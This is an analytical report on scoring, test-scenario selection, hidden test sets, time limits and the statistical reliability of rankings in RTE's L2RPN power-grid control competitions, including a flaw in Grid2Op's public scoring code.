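Researchers can score an agent on their own computers with the class that RTE includes in Grid2Op. RTE says it computes the same score as in the 2020 competitions. The June 2026 version differs from the published rule in its test for quiet weeks and at the top of the scale.

The class needs the reconnection-only agent's losses in order to place the 100 anchor. It should read generation and demand from the stored run and subtract one from the other. Instead it reads demand twice. The difference is zero at every step, 80% of zero is zero, and the 100 anchor sits at a cost of nothing at all. No agent can reach it, since any current heats the lines. In the worked week an agent that finishes with 20% lower losses should score 100. With the anchor at zero its score is

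80 + 20 × (168,000 − 134,400) / 168,000 = 84

It looks like a copying mistake. The stored data include a separate series for generation. Just above the faulty lines of code, two disabled lines read demand and generation correctly, from a reference run that the class no longer uses. An older version probably got this part right, and the programmers may have introduced the mistake when they switched to the reconnection-only agent.

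Even if the class read the right series, it would not follow the published rule. It adds up the losses in megawatts at every step, multiplies the sum by 0.8 and uses the result as a cost, without converting megawatts to megawatt-hours or applying a price. RTE's function for the cost of a single step, which supplies the costs of the agent and both reference runs, does both. In the worked week, the class would get 0.8 × 20 × 2,016 = 32,256, far below the €134,400 that the rule requires. The missing factor is the marginal price divided by 12, so the two omissions would cancel out only at a price of €12 per megawatt-hour. Below €9.60, the 100 anchor would have a higher cost than the 80 anchor.

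The table compares the three versions for an agent that finishes the week in the worked example without paid corrections. In the quiet week, both reference agents have the same cost, so the code drops the anchor at 80.

| Week and saving in losses | Published rule | Code of June 2026 | Same code reading generation correctly, still without a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing agent fails, 10% saving | 90 | 82 | 82.5 |
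| Do-nothing agent fails, 20% saving | 100 | 84 | 85 |
| Do-nothing agent finishes, 10% saving | 50 | 10 | 12 |
| Do-nothing agent finishes, 20% saving | 100 | 20 | 25 |

The quiet weeks are affected most. The organisers promised entrants a special reward for reducing losses in those weeks, but the public code awards a fifth of it.

The fault is at least two years older than the June 2026 copy. A May 2024 copy of RTE's class has the same line that uses demand instead of generation, and the same 100 anchor without a price. It also contains the disabled lines, so the version they come from predates May 2024.

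It is unclear whether the competition servers used the faulty lines. In 2020 the organisers kept the servers on Grid2Op version 1.2.2 for the validation and test phases, and published the exact software image so that entrants could reproduce the setup. The platform ran each entry in two steps, one to play the scenarios and one to compute the scores. The organisers did not state on the competition page whether the scoring step called the public class, and the two copies of the class date from years after the competition.

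The results do not settle it either. If no agent cut its losses below those of the reference run, the published rule and the faulty code give the same scores in every week that the do-nothing agent failed to finish, apart from the small effect of the missing conversion to hours. The scores would differ in quiet weeks, where an agent with 10% lower losses would have received 50 points under the published rule and 10 from the code. For researchers who have used the public class since, scores above 80 and positive scores in quiet weeks are certainly too low under the organisers' rule.

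Comparisons with published papers need the same care, because the papers do not always state the rule correctly. Marot and colleagues describe a score of 100 as a further 20% reduction in operating cost after a completed scenario, which agrees with the website. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues instead measure the saving relative to the do-nothing agent's cost. In their text, a saving of 80% earns 100 points and a saving of 40% earns 50, but in the caption of their results figure, 100 points correspond to a saving of 20%.

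In the worked week, neither version matches the organisers' scale. A cost 80% below the do-nothing agent's is about €1.7 million. An agent reaches that cost if its grid collapses 15 hours before the end, and the organisers' formula gives it 65 points. A cost 20% below is about €6.8 million, which corresponds to a blackout 60% of the way through the week and a score of 16. The caption comes close to the organisers' rule only in scenarios that the do-nothing agent finishes, which were three out of 20 in the experiments of Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues. They report that their trained agents saved more than 80% in many scenarios. Where the do-nothing agent had failed, a saving that large means that the trained agents avoided most of the blackout charge, and it could correspond to any score from the sixties upwards on the organisers' scale.

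## Choosing the test scenarios

An average score over 24 weeks depends heavily on which weeks are chosen. If most are mild, every cautious agent completes them and the scores bunch together. If most are too hard, every agent fails and the ranking depends on which agents last a few hours longer. To avoid both problems, the organisers have picked test scenarios by hand instead of drawing them at random.

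### Realism, feasibility and interest

Marot and colleagues set three principles for choosing scenarios in the 2019 competition. Scenarios had to be realistic, with demand, generation and operating rules resembling those of a real power system. They had to be feasible, so that some sequence of permitted actions would reach the end. They also had to be interesting, with some that were hard to finish and a majority that were complicated to run well.

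A scenario becomes more interesting as the number of ways to survive it shrinks, but it becomes infeasible when none are left, and nobody can tell in advance when that will happen. If any agent finishes a scenario, the organisers know that it is feasible. If every agent they try fails, they learn little about whether it is feasible, because there are far too many sequences of actions to test. A scenario that defeats all the reference agents may therefore be the most useful one in the set, or it may be impossible and waste a place.

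The organisers also made the 2019 scenarios less realistic by leaving out maintenance and sudden outages, because these would usually have made a scenario impossible on a grid of 14 substations. They used only winter months, when demand peaks.

The organizers measured difficulty by running simple agents. The do-nothing agent kept the grid in its standard layout and did much better than random switching. A fixed-topology agent also never acted, but kept the grid in a different layout for the whole scenario. A greedy agent simulated every single action at each step and took the one with the best immediate result, which tended to leave the grid stuck in a poor layout.

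### Difficulty through line limits

The organisers mainly used the lines' thermal limits to balance the scenarios' feasibility against their interest, as Marot explained in the slide presentation *Learning to Run a Power Network in a sustainable world* (2020). The 14-substation test grid comes without limits, so the organisers had to invent them. Engineers size a new line for the flows they expect over a year, so a realistic limit is close to the largest flow that occurs. Some lines should have lower limits, because they are a few years old and the flows around them have changed. Those lines are congested a few percent of the time.

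If every line's limit were above its largest flow, the do-nothing agent would finish every scenario, but if the limits are too low, rerouting power can't relieve the overloads. On the 2019 grid, only two corridors connect the transmission grid in the south with the distribution grid in the north, so no rerouting can help if both are overloaded at once. Marot and colleagues therefore tightened the limits mainly along the western corridor and set those of the other lines above the largest flow seen in the standard layout.

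With these limits, overloads appeared 3% of the time when the do-nothing agent ran the grid. The organisers counted them by weekday and hour over 50 month-long scenarios. Of about 18,100 overloads, half fell between 18:00 and 22:00, when demand peaks, and almost a third between 10:00 and 14:00, when solar output peaks. Wednesdays had 37% of the overloads and weekends less than 0.5%, so a one-day scenario drawn at random would have a two-in-seven chance of falling on a weekend and testing almost nothing.

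To check feasibility, the organisers ran a set of agents with fixed topologies selected by experts, which together solved 85% of the overloads. The true share of solvable overloads may be higher, since changing the topology during the day could solve some that no fixed topology can. But finishing a scenario is harder than solving each overload separately, because the evening may need a different topology from the one that worked at noon, and the agent has to switch between them within the limits on how often it may act.

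### Ten scenarios for 2019

The organisers then chose ten test scenarios, applying the same criteria as for the validation scenarios on which entrants received feedback:

- Difficulty ranged from scenarios without any overload to scenarios that none of the fixed-topology agents could finish. The organisers also wanted this range to make ties less likely.
- Some scenarios had overloads in the morning and others at the evening peak, under high demand or high renewable output.
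- The scenarios covered different days of the week.
- They lasted from one to three days, because short scenarios favour greedy agents and long ones favour agents that keep the grid stable.

Some test scenarios were designed to catch agents that act unnecessarily. In one, no overload ever appeared, so only the agent's own actions could cause a blackout. In others, the overloads went away by themselves, and an agent that reacted strongly could only make things worse.

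Marot reports two easy scenarios, six medium and two hard. The do-nothing agent finished the easy ones. It failed the medium ones, but at least one of the organisers' simple agents solved them. None of those agents solved the hard ones, but three teams finished all ten scenarios, which showed that the hard ones were feasible.

A later experiment by Marot and colleagues casts doubt on what those ten scenarios measured. They ran the leading agents on a larger batch of month-long training scenarios. The winning agent failed five times, LearningRL's agent eleven times, and an expert system called Smart Dispatcher nine times. This reversed the order of LearningRL and Smart Dispatcher from the competition, where LearningRL had a perfect record and Smart Dispatcher failed one test scenario.

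The longer scenarios probably explain part of this, since no test scenario had lasted more than three days. The definition of a medium scenario may explain some of the rest, because an agent with a small set of actions can do very well if a fixed layout can solve six scenarios out of ten. LearningRL's agent had learned to act at only two substations. Marot and colleagues concluded that they should adjust or extend their selection criteria.

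### Two weeks for every month in 2020

For each track of the second 2020 competition, the organisers chose 24 week-long test scenarios, two from each month, starting on different weekdays. They told entrants on CodaLab that they had "cherry picked" the weeks to offer different levels of difficulty. In their analysis of the competition, Marot and colleagues add that the weeks were meant to represent the problems operators face, such as overloads from high demand or high renewable output.

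Under the new score, easy scenarios instead served mostly to penalise needless or clumsy actions, because an agent earned 0 points for merely finishing a quiet week and could lose up to 100 for a blackout.

In the adaptability track, the organisers hid the generation mix of the test weeks as well as the weeks themselves. Entrants trained on five datasets in which renewable plants supplied between 10% and 30% of the power, and expected test mixes within that range. The test weeks had renewable shares of 17%, 22%, 27% and 32%. Marot and colleagues describe the 32% mix, which lay just outside the training range, as an additional test of extrapolation.

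The weeks that no agent finished all came from the two mixes other than 17% and 22%. This looks like a failure to extrapolate, but a more heavily loaded grid could equally explain it. Marot and colleagues found the same difficulty in the 32% weeks that they considered hard but possible. Too much renewable power had to leave the area around substation 61, sometimes while lines in the south were also overloaded. Such a bottleneck would also trouble an agent trained on the 32% mix. To separate the explanations, the organisers would have needed to test such an agent on the same weeks.

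### Weeks that nobody finished

In nine robustness weeks and seven adaptability weeks, every agent failed. Marot and colleagues later used the best agents' runs to judge which of these weeks had been feasible.

| Track | Weeks | When | Judgement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 4 | January, April, October, November | Hard, but possible with topology actions alone |
| Robustness | 3 | February, March, December | Possible with redispatching as well |
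| Robustness | 2 | November, December | Nearly impossible without tools that agents lacked, such as voltage control or cutting off some consumers |
| Adaptability | 3 | October, November (two) | Impossible, because the week began with many overloads |
| Adaptability | 4 | 32% renewable mix | Hard, but possible |

Seven of the nine robustness weeks fell between November and March, when demand is high. The two-per-month rule therefore put many of the hardest problems into fewer than half of the test weeks.

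The judgements in the table are less firm than they look. One of the two "nearly impossible" weeks is a December week that Marot and colleagues also studied in detail. The winning agent survived a severe attack on a major line that ended every other agent's run, then failed after a later attack. Marot and colleagues write that a human could most probably have dealt with the later attack. This is hard to reconcile with rating the week nearly impossible, unless the two judgements assume different starting points. They judged feasibility from the state of the grid when the agent failed, which was partly the result of the agent's own earlier switching. Even if there was no way out of that state, another agent might have avoided it.

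After the 2019 competition, the organisers (Marot and colleagues) built an "oracle" that used the full future of each scenario to find out how much better the agents could have done. They chose a handful of useful settings at five substations and four lines, which combine into about 8,600 layouts, and ran every test scenario under thousands of layouts in parallel. Then they linked the layouts that an agent could legally move between from one step to the next and searched for the path with the highest score. The search would also show whether any path reaches the end of a scenario without a blackout. It would have been far harder on the 2020 grids, because agents had many more switching actions and could also redispatch generators. The robustness track's opponent also aimed at heavily loaded lines, so its attacks depended partly on the agent's own choices.

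### Filtering out hopeless starts

The three impossible adaptability weeks were the clearest mistakes in the set. Several lines were overloaded at the first step, so an agent had no chance to prepare and had time for only about three substation changes before the lines tripped. The series always began at midnight, when solar plants produce nothing, so strong autumn wind probably caused the overloads.

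An agent can lose points in such weeks but can hardly gain any. When the do-nothing agent fails within the first hour or two, another agent loses several points for each step by which it falls short of that time, but gains less than one point for each extra hour it survives. The best choice is then to do nothing. Even if every agent did so, three weeks at 0 would lower the highest possible average from 80 to 70 for agents that don't reduce losses.

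Marot and colleagues did not specify how their proposed filter for such "hot starts" should work. The simplest version would discard any week in which a line is overloaded at the first step, but this would also remove starts that a good agent could rescue. A more careful version could discard a week only if more lines are overloaded than an agent could relieve before they trip. Alternatively, the organisers could begin the week some hours earlier to give the agent time to prepare the grid. An agent starts from the standard layout, whereas an operator coming on shift takes over a grid that colleagues have already prepared for the evening.

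### How Chronix2Grid makes a week

The organisers use synthetic weeks rather than recorded ones. Since 2020 these have come from Chronix2Grid, RTE's open-source generator of demand and production series. Chronix2Grid's *Description of implemented models* gives its formulas, which combine fixed patterns with random noise. Grid operators rarely release data on every consumer and generator, because it concerns sensitive infrastructure and commercial information. The test grids are also not real grids, and no history exists for a grid whose 32% share of renewables was chosen for an experiment.

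The noise begins as independent random numbers from a normal distribution, placed on a coarse grid of points in space and time. The program interpolates between these points, so that neighbouring plants and successive moments receive similar values. For demand at one site it then calculates

demand = maximum × weekly pattern × (seasonal pattern + σ × noise)

where σ sets the strength of the noise, which stands for temperature. The seasonal pattern is a cosine that equals 1 at the start of December and 4/7 in June. The same hour of the week therefore needs only 57% as much power in June as in December, which goes a long way towards explaining why the hard weeks fall in winter.

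Solar output follows a yearly pattern multiplied by noise. The formula for wind is exponential, so calm periods stay calm and windy ones become much stronger. It combines noise at three timescales, which are five hours, one day and two weeks in the documentation's example. With all noise at zero, a wind farm produces about 28% of its maximum in December and 15% in June. If the two slower noise terms both rise to 1, it produces about 67% and 23%. Wind output and demand therefore tend to be high in the same months.

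The program finds the cheapest combination of hydro, nuclear and thermal output that covers the demand left after wind and solar, within each plant's minimum, maximum and ramp limits and the seasonal limits on water reservoirs. The documentation lists no line limits among these constraints. This resembles many European markets, where trading within a country ignores bottlenecks inside the grid and the operator deals with the overloads afterwards. It also leaves overloads for the agents to deal with, because a schedule that respected every line limit would cause few.

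Chronix2Grid lets its users compare the results with reference data from grid operators and from a public database of renewable output, using a set of indicators. A good match on such indicators can coexist with missing extremes, and the formulas suggest several:

- Cold spells. In the example settings, the temperature noise changes over about seven hours. Demand in a January week therefore stays close to the seasonal average, while a real cold spell can raise it for many days, especially in France, where many homes use electric heating.
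- Weather that affects everything at once. Demand, wind and sun each have their own noise, so a cold week without wind can occur only by coincidence.
- Storms. Nothing in the formulas connects wind output with line failures, although a real storm can raise the one and cause the other.
- Holidays. The demand pattern repeats every week.

The package can also generate wind and solar output with neural networks trained on historical data. The supplied networks work in two-hour steps and two-day blocks and do not account for the seasons, so they are a poor fit for weeks divided into five-minute steps.

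The training scenarios come from the same generator as the hidden test weeks, and in 2020 the organisers pointed entrants to the program so that they could make more. A high score on the hidden weeks therefore shows that an agent can handle new scenarios from a generator it has practised on, often for hundreds of simulated years. It does not show how the agent would handle a kind of week that the generator cannot produce.

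### The sets since 2022

For 2022, Serré and colleagues adjusted Chronix2Grid to favour renewable plants and penalise fossil ones, and allowed it to waste surplus wind and solar power when making the schedule. This produced 32 years of training scenarios with less than 3% fossil generation. They say they chose the test scenarios carefully to represent the problems grid operators face, much as in 2020, and they gave entrants sample scenarios that met the same criteria.

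They also found that the choice of scenarios matters in training. Their reference agent learned more from a single hard week in February, when consumption is high, than from all the available scenarios. They had not yet established why, but one likely reason is that most weeks contain few moments in which an action makes any difference.

The organisers have published little about the criteria since. On CodaLab's *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023) page, they say only that they chose the validation and test scenarios by the same rules. The previous year's page (CodaLab, 2022) has the same sentence. It is unclear how they picked the weeks for 2026. In that edition, the choice of week also does not fully determine the difficulty. Krame Kadurha and colleagues explain that the opponent in each region draws a hidden schedule of attacks when a run begins, so the same demand and generation can come with different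 outages unless the organisers fix the random numbers.

### Hard cases or a random sample

The strongest reason to choose test weeks by hand is to catch rare failures. An agent that would cause a blackout in one week out of 100 has a 79% chance of getting through 24 random weeks without one. At that rate it would cause a blackout about every two years, which no operator would accept. Hard weeks reveal such weaknesses in far fewer runs, which matters because the organisers limit each entry's computing time.

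The drawback is that the average estimates an agent's performance on the organisers' mixture of easy and hard weeks rather than over a year. The table compares the 2019 proportions with a hypothetical year in which 70% of weeks are easy, 25% medium and 5% hard, using invented success rates for two agents.

| Agent | Finishes easy weeks | Medium | Hard | Finishes overall, 2019 proportions | Finishes overall, hypothetical year |
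|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely acts | 99% | 85% | 10% | 73% | 91% |
| Acts often | 90% | 85% | 40% | 77% | 86% |

The agent that acts frequently wins on the test set but would cause more blackouts over the year, because it occasionally causes one in a quiet week. Both results are correct but measure different things, and an operator choosing a system would want to know both.

Researchers who use the competition grids for their own work choose test scenarios in both ways. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) uses ten three-day scenarios at several levels of difficulty for its test on the WCCI 2020 grid. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) holds out a tenth of 1,004 generated scenarios for testing, each 28 days long, which is much closer to a random sample.

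The number of scenarios matters as well as how they are chosen. If an agent finishes half of its scenarios, scoring 80 on each, and scores about 0 on each of the others, its average over ten random scenarios has a standard error of about 13 points. The error falls to about 8 points with 24 scenarios and 4 with 100. Hand-picking the scenarios does not remove this uncertainty, because another selection under the same criteria would give a different result.

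Serré and colleagues' best single agent scored 22.46 on the validation scenarios and 26.80 on the test scenarios, while a combination of 14 agents scored 23.58 and 24.47. The combination was better on the validation scenarios but worse on the test scenarios, although the organisers had chosen both sets in the same way. The single agent also scored higher on the test scenarios even though Serré and colleagues had tuned its settings on the validation scenarios, which would normally make its validation score higher.

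The organisers could keep the hard weeks and still estimate performance over a year. They would need to run the do-nothing agent and their other simple agents on a few hundred random weeks from Chronix2Grid, then publish the share of weeks at each level of difficulty with the results. Anyone could then weight an agent's scores by how common each kind of week is. The weights for the hard weeks would be small, and an agent's failure rate in those weeks would remain uncertain because the test set has only a few of them.

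## Keeping the scenarios hidden and ranking the entries

An entrant who had seen the test weeks beforehand could search for a sequence of switching actions that works for each week and submit a program that replays those sequences. To prevent this, the organisers have entrants upload their code to CodaLab, the platform that hosts the competitions. CodaLab's servers run the code and return scores and logs.

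This arrangement makes entering harder, because a program that works at home may fail on the organisers' servers. Marot and colleagues surveyed the entrants after the second 2020 competition, and ease of submission received the lowest rating of any question, 3.6 out of 5. Only 16 of the 64 teams answered, and those that had given up were probably the least likely to respond.

### What each phase reveals

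The earliest editions had two phases. CodaLab's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2019) lists a development phase and a final phase, to which the platform automatically forwarded each entrant's last submission. CodaLab's *L2RPN WCCI 2020 Competition* (2020) has the same structure. The organisers added a warm-up phase for the second 2020 competition and kept it in 2021, 2022 and 2023.

The warm-up phase lasted from 8 July to mid-August 2020. Entrants could submit agents and see their scores on a leaderboard, but the organisers could still change the software and the rules. They used the phase to fix bugs, add packages that entrants requested and adjust the difficulty of the validation scenarios. They then froze the software so that later scores would be comparable.

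In the validation phase, which ran until late October, the server tested each submission on a fixed set of 24 hidden weeks. According to CodaLab, entrants could see the score and the number of steps survived in every week, the operating cost at each step, and an animation of the agent on one scenario. They could submit up to 20 times a day and 1,000 times in the phase. The leaderboard showed only a team's latest submission, even if an earlier one had scored higher.

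The test phase took place once, in November. The organisers chose 24 new weeks by the same method, and the server ran each team's last validation submission on them. These scores decided the final ranking, and entrants couldn't correct anything afterwards. By 2022 the rules specified the last *successful* submission, which protected teams whose final upload crashed.

Entrants can learn a lot from the validation phase without seeing the weeks. If an agent survives 1,150 steps of a week in every attempt, the team knows that the problem occurs at about 23:50 on the fourth day, since every week starts at midnight. The team can then try variants until one gets past that point, but it can't tell from the score on that week whether the variant is a better agent in general or only suits that evening.

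An agent also observes the whole grid while it runs, so it could write the demand and generation of the hidden weeks into its log. The 2020 rules banned changes to the environment but did not mention recording it. Marot and colleagues report no such case, and the recordings would not have helped in the final ranking, which used separate test weeks.

### Time limits

For the 2019 competition, Marot and colleagues limited each scenario to 20 minutes, ten times the running time of the do-nothing agent, to reflect the time pressure in a control room. This allows about 1.4 seconds per step in a three-day scenario.

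The second 2020 competition had a time limit of 30 minutes for all 24 weeks together, and an entry that exceeded it scored -100. The competition page's terms and conditions also allowed 30 minutes, but its instructions said that the server would ignore a submission after 20.

The 24 weeks contain 48,384 steps, so 30 minutes allows 37 milliseconds per step, including the simulator's own running time. CodaLab's page gives the simulator's speed on a desktop computer for the grid of the robustness track. The default version ran 22 steps a second, so the simulator alone would have taken 37 minutes. The organisers used a faster version that ran 618 steps a second and took 78 seconds.

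That left nearly 29 minutes for the agent. If testing one action in the built-in simulation takes as long as one step of the simulator, the agent could run about a million tests in the whole evaluation, or 22 per step. An agent that tried all of the roughly 70,000 possible actions whenever it was in trouble could do so only 15 times in 24 weeks. It could search a list of 1,000 actions 44 times a week, or a list of 200 about 220 times a week.

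The time limit therefore puts methods that search while the grid is running at a disadvantage, such as tree search, optimisation and expert systems that simulate many remedies. In 2019 one team using tree search considered only line switching to finish in time, although opening a line on a loaded grid often makes matters worse. LearningRL's agent, which had learned its responses in training, never used the simulation. By 2020 all the leading teams had cut their lists of actions to at most 1,000 before submitting.

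Computing before the submission did not count towards the limit, which favoured learned agents. The winning team in 2020, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, trained its agent on 500 processor cores. Simpler methods could still compete within the limit. The entry that came second on the adaptability track was an expert system that simulated an ordered list of 200 actions.

The sudden drop to -100 also creates a risk in the final run. An agent that survives longer has more steps to compute, so an entry that takes 28 minutes on the validation weeks could exceed the time limit on test weeks that it handles better. Teams had to leave a margin to avoid this.

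An operator has five minutes for each step, about 8,000 times the 2020 limit. Server capacity alone would justify a tight limit, since 2,700 submissions of 30 minutes each would keep a single machine busy for 56 days. Among the 2026 entries, the controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues computed for about 84 seconds per week of simulated time, compared with the 75 seconds that the 2020 limit allowed for agent and simulator together. The other four leading entries used between 32 and 278 seconds. The comparison with 2020 is rough because the hardware and the grid were different. Kadurha's controller needed less than 0.77 seconds in 99% of its steps, and its slowest decision took 10.2 seconds, which would still be fast enough for a control room.

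### The 2020 leaderboard

Entrants made more than 2,700 submissions in the validation phase of the second 2020 competition, compared with 200 to 300 in the whole 2019 competition and 700 to 800 at WCCI 2020. The table shows the six highest final scores on each track. The organisers' expert system scored about 25.

| Place | Robustness track | Adaptability track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.26 | 51.06 |
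| 2 | 46.89 | 49.32 |
| 3 | 44.62 | 49.26 |
| 4 | 43.16 | 42.70 |
| 5 | 41.38 | 28.02 |
| 6 | 39.68 | 27.94 |

Baidu's team won both tracks. On the robustness track, the three leading teams had all reached about 45 points by the middle of the competition and then stopped improving. Ten days before the end, Baidu's team switched to evolutionary training, which makes random changes to many copies of an agent and keeps the ones that do best. This raised its score by about 10 points.

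### Tuning to the validation weeks

Marot and colleagues report that the best teams finished in the same order in the validation and test phases, with similar scores, except for UN-aiGridOperator, which scored 10 points lower on the test weeks. That team had won the prize for open submissions, entries whose code other teams could copy during the competition. Marot and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the team had adapted its agent to peculiarities of the validation weeks.

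The team's final scores were 34.72 on the robustness track and 16.76 on the other. If the loss occurred on the robustness track, the team's validation score was about 45, which would have put it level with third place instead of seventh. The best open submissions combined parts of earlier ones. If their makers kept those parts because they raised the validation score, each round of copying could have added to the overfitting.

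Teams can overfit without intending to. The 2,700 submissions amount to about 42 per team. Suppose a team tries 42 equally good variants of an agent, and the difference between two variants' scores on a single week has a standard deviation of 19 points (derived below from a 2026 experiment). Over 24 weeks, the highest-scoring variant will on average score about 6 points above its expected score. The team will submit that variant, and its score will on average drop by those 6 points on the test weeks. A loss of 10 points is therefore not surprising for a team that relied on small, repeated adjustments.

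The stable order at the top is only weak evidence that the other teams avoided this. All the teams tuned their agents on the same 24 weeks, so their validation scores may all have been inflated by similar amounts, which would leave the order unchanged. The similarity between validation and test scores is better evidence, but Marot and colleagues did not publish the two sets of scores next to each other, so readers can't see how similar they were.

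The same problem appeared on a smaller scale in 2019, when two teams, Kamikaze and Smart Dispatcher, completed all the validation scenarios but each failed one of the ten test scenarios.

### How large a difference has to be

To compare two agents fairly, one can run both on the same scenarios, subtract one score from the other in each scenario, and average the differences. This paired comparison removes the effect of weeks that are hard for everybody. Some noise remains, because one agent may be lucky in a few weeks. If the differences have standard deviation s over n scenarios, the average difference has a standard error of

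s / √n

If the average difference exceeds about twice this value, it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, by the usual 5% standard. The exact multiple is 2.26 for 10 scenarios, 2.07 for 24 and 1.97 for 208.

The result depends on s, and the competitions provide two estimates of it. The first comes from two versions of the controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered in 2026, which differed in one setting. Over 208 weeks, the average difference was 0.78 points, or 0.58 standard errors, so the standard error was about 1.3 points and s was about 19.

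The second comes from 2019, when Marot and colleagues published the scores of the winning agent and Smart Dispatcher for each of the ten test scenarios. A score of 100 matches the result of the "oracle" that knew the future. The winner averaged 72.3 and Smart Dispatcher 42.8. The difference was 100.7 points in one scenario, -11 in another and 0 in a third, and s across all ten was 32.

A third value, s = 40, is an assumption. It applies to two agents that are equally good overall but differ by 80 points in a quarter of the weeks, when one finishes and the other fails. The table gives the smallest average difference, in points, that would count as more than luck.

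| Standard deviation of the differences | 10 scenarios | 24 scenarios | 208 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (two versions of one controller, 2026) | 14 | 8 | 2.6 |
| 32 (two different agents, 2019) | 23 | 14 | 4.4 |
| 40 (assumed) | 29 | 17 | 5.5 |

The calculation treats the scenarios as random draws, but the organisers picked the 2019 and 2020 scenarios by hand, so the thresholds are only approximate. They still show that some of the rankings mean little. With 24 weeks, Baidu's lead of 12.4 points on the robustness track exceeds the threshold only if s is below about 29. The teams in second to fifth place were within 5.5 points of each other, which is less than the lowest threshold. On the adaptability track, first and third place were 1.8 points apart, and second and third only 0.06.

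Baidu's win is more convincing than its lead on one track suggests, because the team also led in the validation phase, which used different weeks. Marot and colleagues report a second evaluation of the three leading robustness agents, from a separate study of training with an opponent. Baidu's agent scored 61.05, the second-placed agent 52.42 and the third 45.00. The order was the same, but the second agent scored 5.5 points higher than on the final leaderboard. Marot and colleagues do not explain this increase, which is more than twice the gap between second and third place in the competition.

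The rules for open submissions also relied on small differences. To count as original, an entry based on someone else's code had to raise the score by 3 points, or cut computing time by a quarter without losing more than a point. On 24 weeks, a 3-point improvement can easily be luck.

The 2019 winner led Smart Dispatcher by 29.5 points, which is above the 23-point threshold for ten scenarios. But ten scenarios are enough to rank entries only when their scores differ by that much, as an episode from 2026 shows.

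### A misleading lead on ten scenarios

The 2026 edition included a retraining step, in which an agent received new scenarios and could adjust itself before the evaluation. Krame Kadurha and colleagues had prepared two versions of the list of lines that their controller keeps out of service. During this step, the controller tested both lists on ten scenarios, as many as it could run in the hour they had reserved. It would switch to the alternative list only if that list led by more than 1.96 standard errors.

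During the validation phase, the alternative led by 16.5 points on the ten scenarios, and the controller switched to it. The switch raised the score on the 208 validation weeks by only 0.78 points. In the test phase, the same alternative trailed by 4.2 points on the ten scenarios, and the controller kept the original list.

The rule was slightly too lenient, since with ten scenarios the lead should exceed 2.26 standard errors. A lead of 16.5 points would probably have passed the stricter rule too, because with an s of 19 it is 2.7 standard errors. A lead that large would rarely occur by chance if the real advantage were below one point. The ten scenarios came from the training data, so they may also have differed in kind from the 208. In that case, a larger sample of the same training scenarios wouldn't have helped.

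### The unexplained drop in 2026

Krame Kadurha and colleagues made 33 evaluations of 14 versions of their controller on the 208 validation weeks and used the results to decide which parts to keep. The version they submitted completed 184 of these weeks and scored 72.93. It completed 189 of the 208 test weeks but scored only 64.39. They write that they have not yet found the cause.

Choosing the best of 14 versions explains little of the drop. If all 14 had been equally good, with the same s of 19, the best would have appeared about 1.6 points better than it was. An agent that suited only the validation weeks would also probably fail more often on new weeks, but this one failed less often.

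Chance in which weeks were drawn is a better explanation, but probably not a sufficient one. Assuming that scores for single weeks have a standard deviation of 40 points, the averages of two random sets of 208 weeks would differ by 8.5 points or more only about 3% of the time.

The failed weeks can't explain the drop either. If the weeks the controller finished had averaged, say, 78 points in both phases, the 24 failures in the validation phase would have averaged 34 points and the 19 failures in the test phase -71, which is close to the score for an immediate blackout. It is much more likely that the controller scored lower in the weeks it finished in the test phase.

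This could happen if the test set contained more quiet weeks, which the do-nothing agent also completes. A controller that finishes without paid corrections gets about 80 for operating cost in an ordinary week but about 0 in a quiet one. Operating cost makes up 80% of the 2026 score, so an equally good run scores about 64 points less in total in a quiet week.

A rough calculation shows how many quiet weeks this would take. If the controller earned full marks for renewable power, the other 20% of the score, in every week it finished, an ordinary week was worth 84 points and a quiet one 20. If its failed weeks also averaged between 0 and 30 points, the validation score implies between 4 and 16 quiet weeks, and the test score between 39 and 48.

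The figure for the test set is plausible. In local runs by Krame Kadurha and colleagues, the do-nothing agent completed 20% of the scenarios, or 41 of 208 weeks. The validation set would then be the unusual one, with most of the quiet weeks missing. Two sets drawn in the same way would hardly ever differ this much by chance, so either the organisers selected them differently or the opponent's attacks left far fewer quiet weeks in the validation set.

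Two other changes in the weeks could have had a similar effect. If the do-nothing agent lasted longer in the test weeks, the same spending on redispatching would have lowered the score more. If the test weeks were windier or sunnier and the controller had to curtail more, it would have lost points for renewable power. That loss could explain the whole drop only if the average renewable score fell by 43 points on its scale from -100 to 100.

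The organisers could test these explanations by publishing the do-nothing agent's survival time in each week of both sets. Until then, the two scores are weak evidence about whether the controller got worse. The ranking is less affected, since every entry faced the same weeks and the same reference agents. It can still shift, because small differences in cost affect scores much more in quiet weeks than in other weeks.

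### When a competition reopens

The organisers have usually kept each competition open as a public benchmark after the final ranking. They reopened the 2019 competition after it ended and accepted entries until June 2020. From the second 2020 competition on, they have called this a "legacy phase" and invited newcomers to find out whether they would have beaten the winners. The legacy phase lasted two years for the second 2020 competition, ten months for 2022 and about ten weeks for 2023.

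The scenarios can remain on the server during this time, but they lose much of their secrecy because entrants are no longer limited to a single final run and can submit, read the score and try again. The organisers have promised the same environment as in the competition, without specifying whether newcomers face the validation weeks or the test weeks. If they face the test weeks, those would become a second validation set.

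Newcomers also know more about the weeks than the original entrants did. After the 2020 competition, Marot and colleagues published survival times for every test week, named the weeks that no agent finished, and described the attack and the bottleneck that caused some of the failures. The winners also had to publish their code. This information is valuable for research, but it makes a legacy score of 60 weaker evidence of a good agent than a 59 in the original test.

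The organisers' small practice competition has never had a final test on unseen scenarios. CodaLab's *L2RPN Sandbox, on the case14 file* (2020) lists only a development phase, from April 2020 to March 2025, with a highest score of 65.09. Entrants had almost five years to tune their agents to the same feedback, so it is unclear how well the top agent would do on new scenarios.

Researchers who hold out their own scenarios can avoid this problem. *Learning to Run Power Networks* uses about 100 held-out scenarios, ten times as many as the original 2019 test. But the agent's designers also hold the test data, so readers have to trust that they didn't look at the results while still changing the agent. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare, because each paper uses its own scenarios.

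The organisers can restore secrecy with fairly little work. Their generator can produce new weeks for the same grid, and only the reference agents have to run on them before scoring can begin. However, scores on the new weeks would not be comparable with the old leaderboard unless the organisers also reran the earlier winners.

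## Rewarding agents for more than avoiding a blackout

Every edition has also given points for running the grid well. In 2019 these points were for spare capacity on the lines, and in 2020 they were for lower energy losses. Later editions added points for useful warnings to human operators and for using the available wind and solar power. Agents responded to some of these incentives and largely ignored others.

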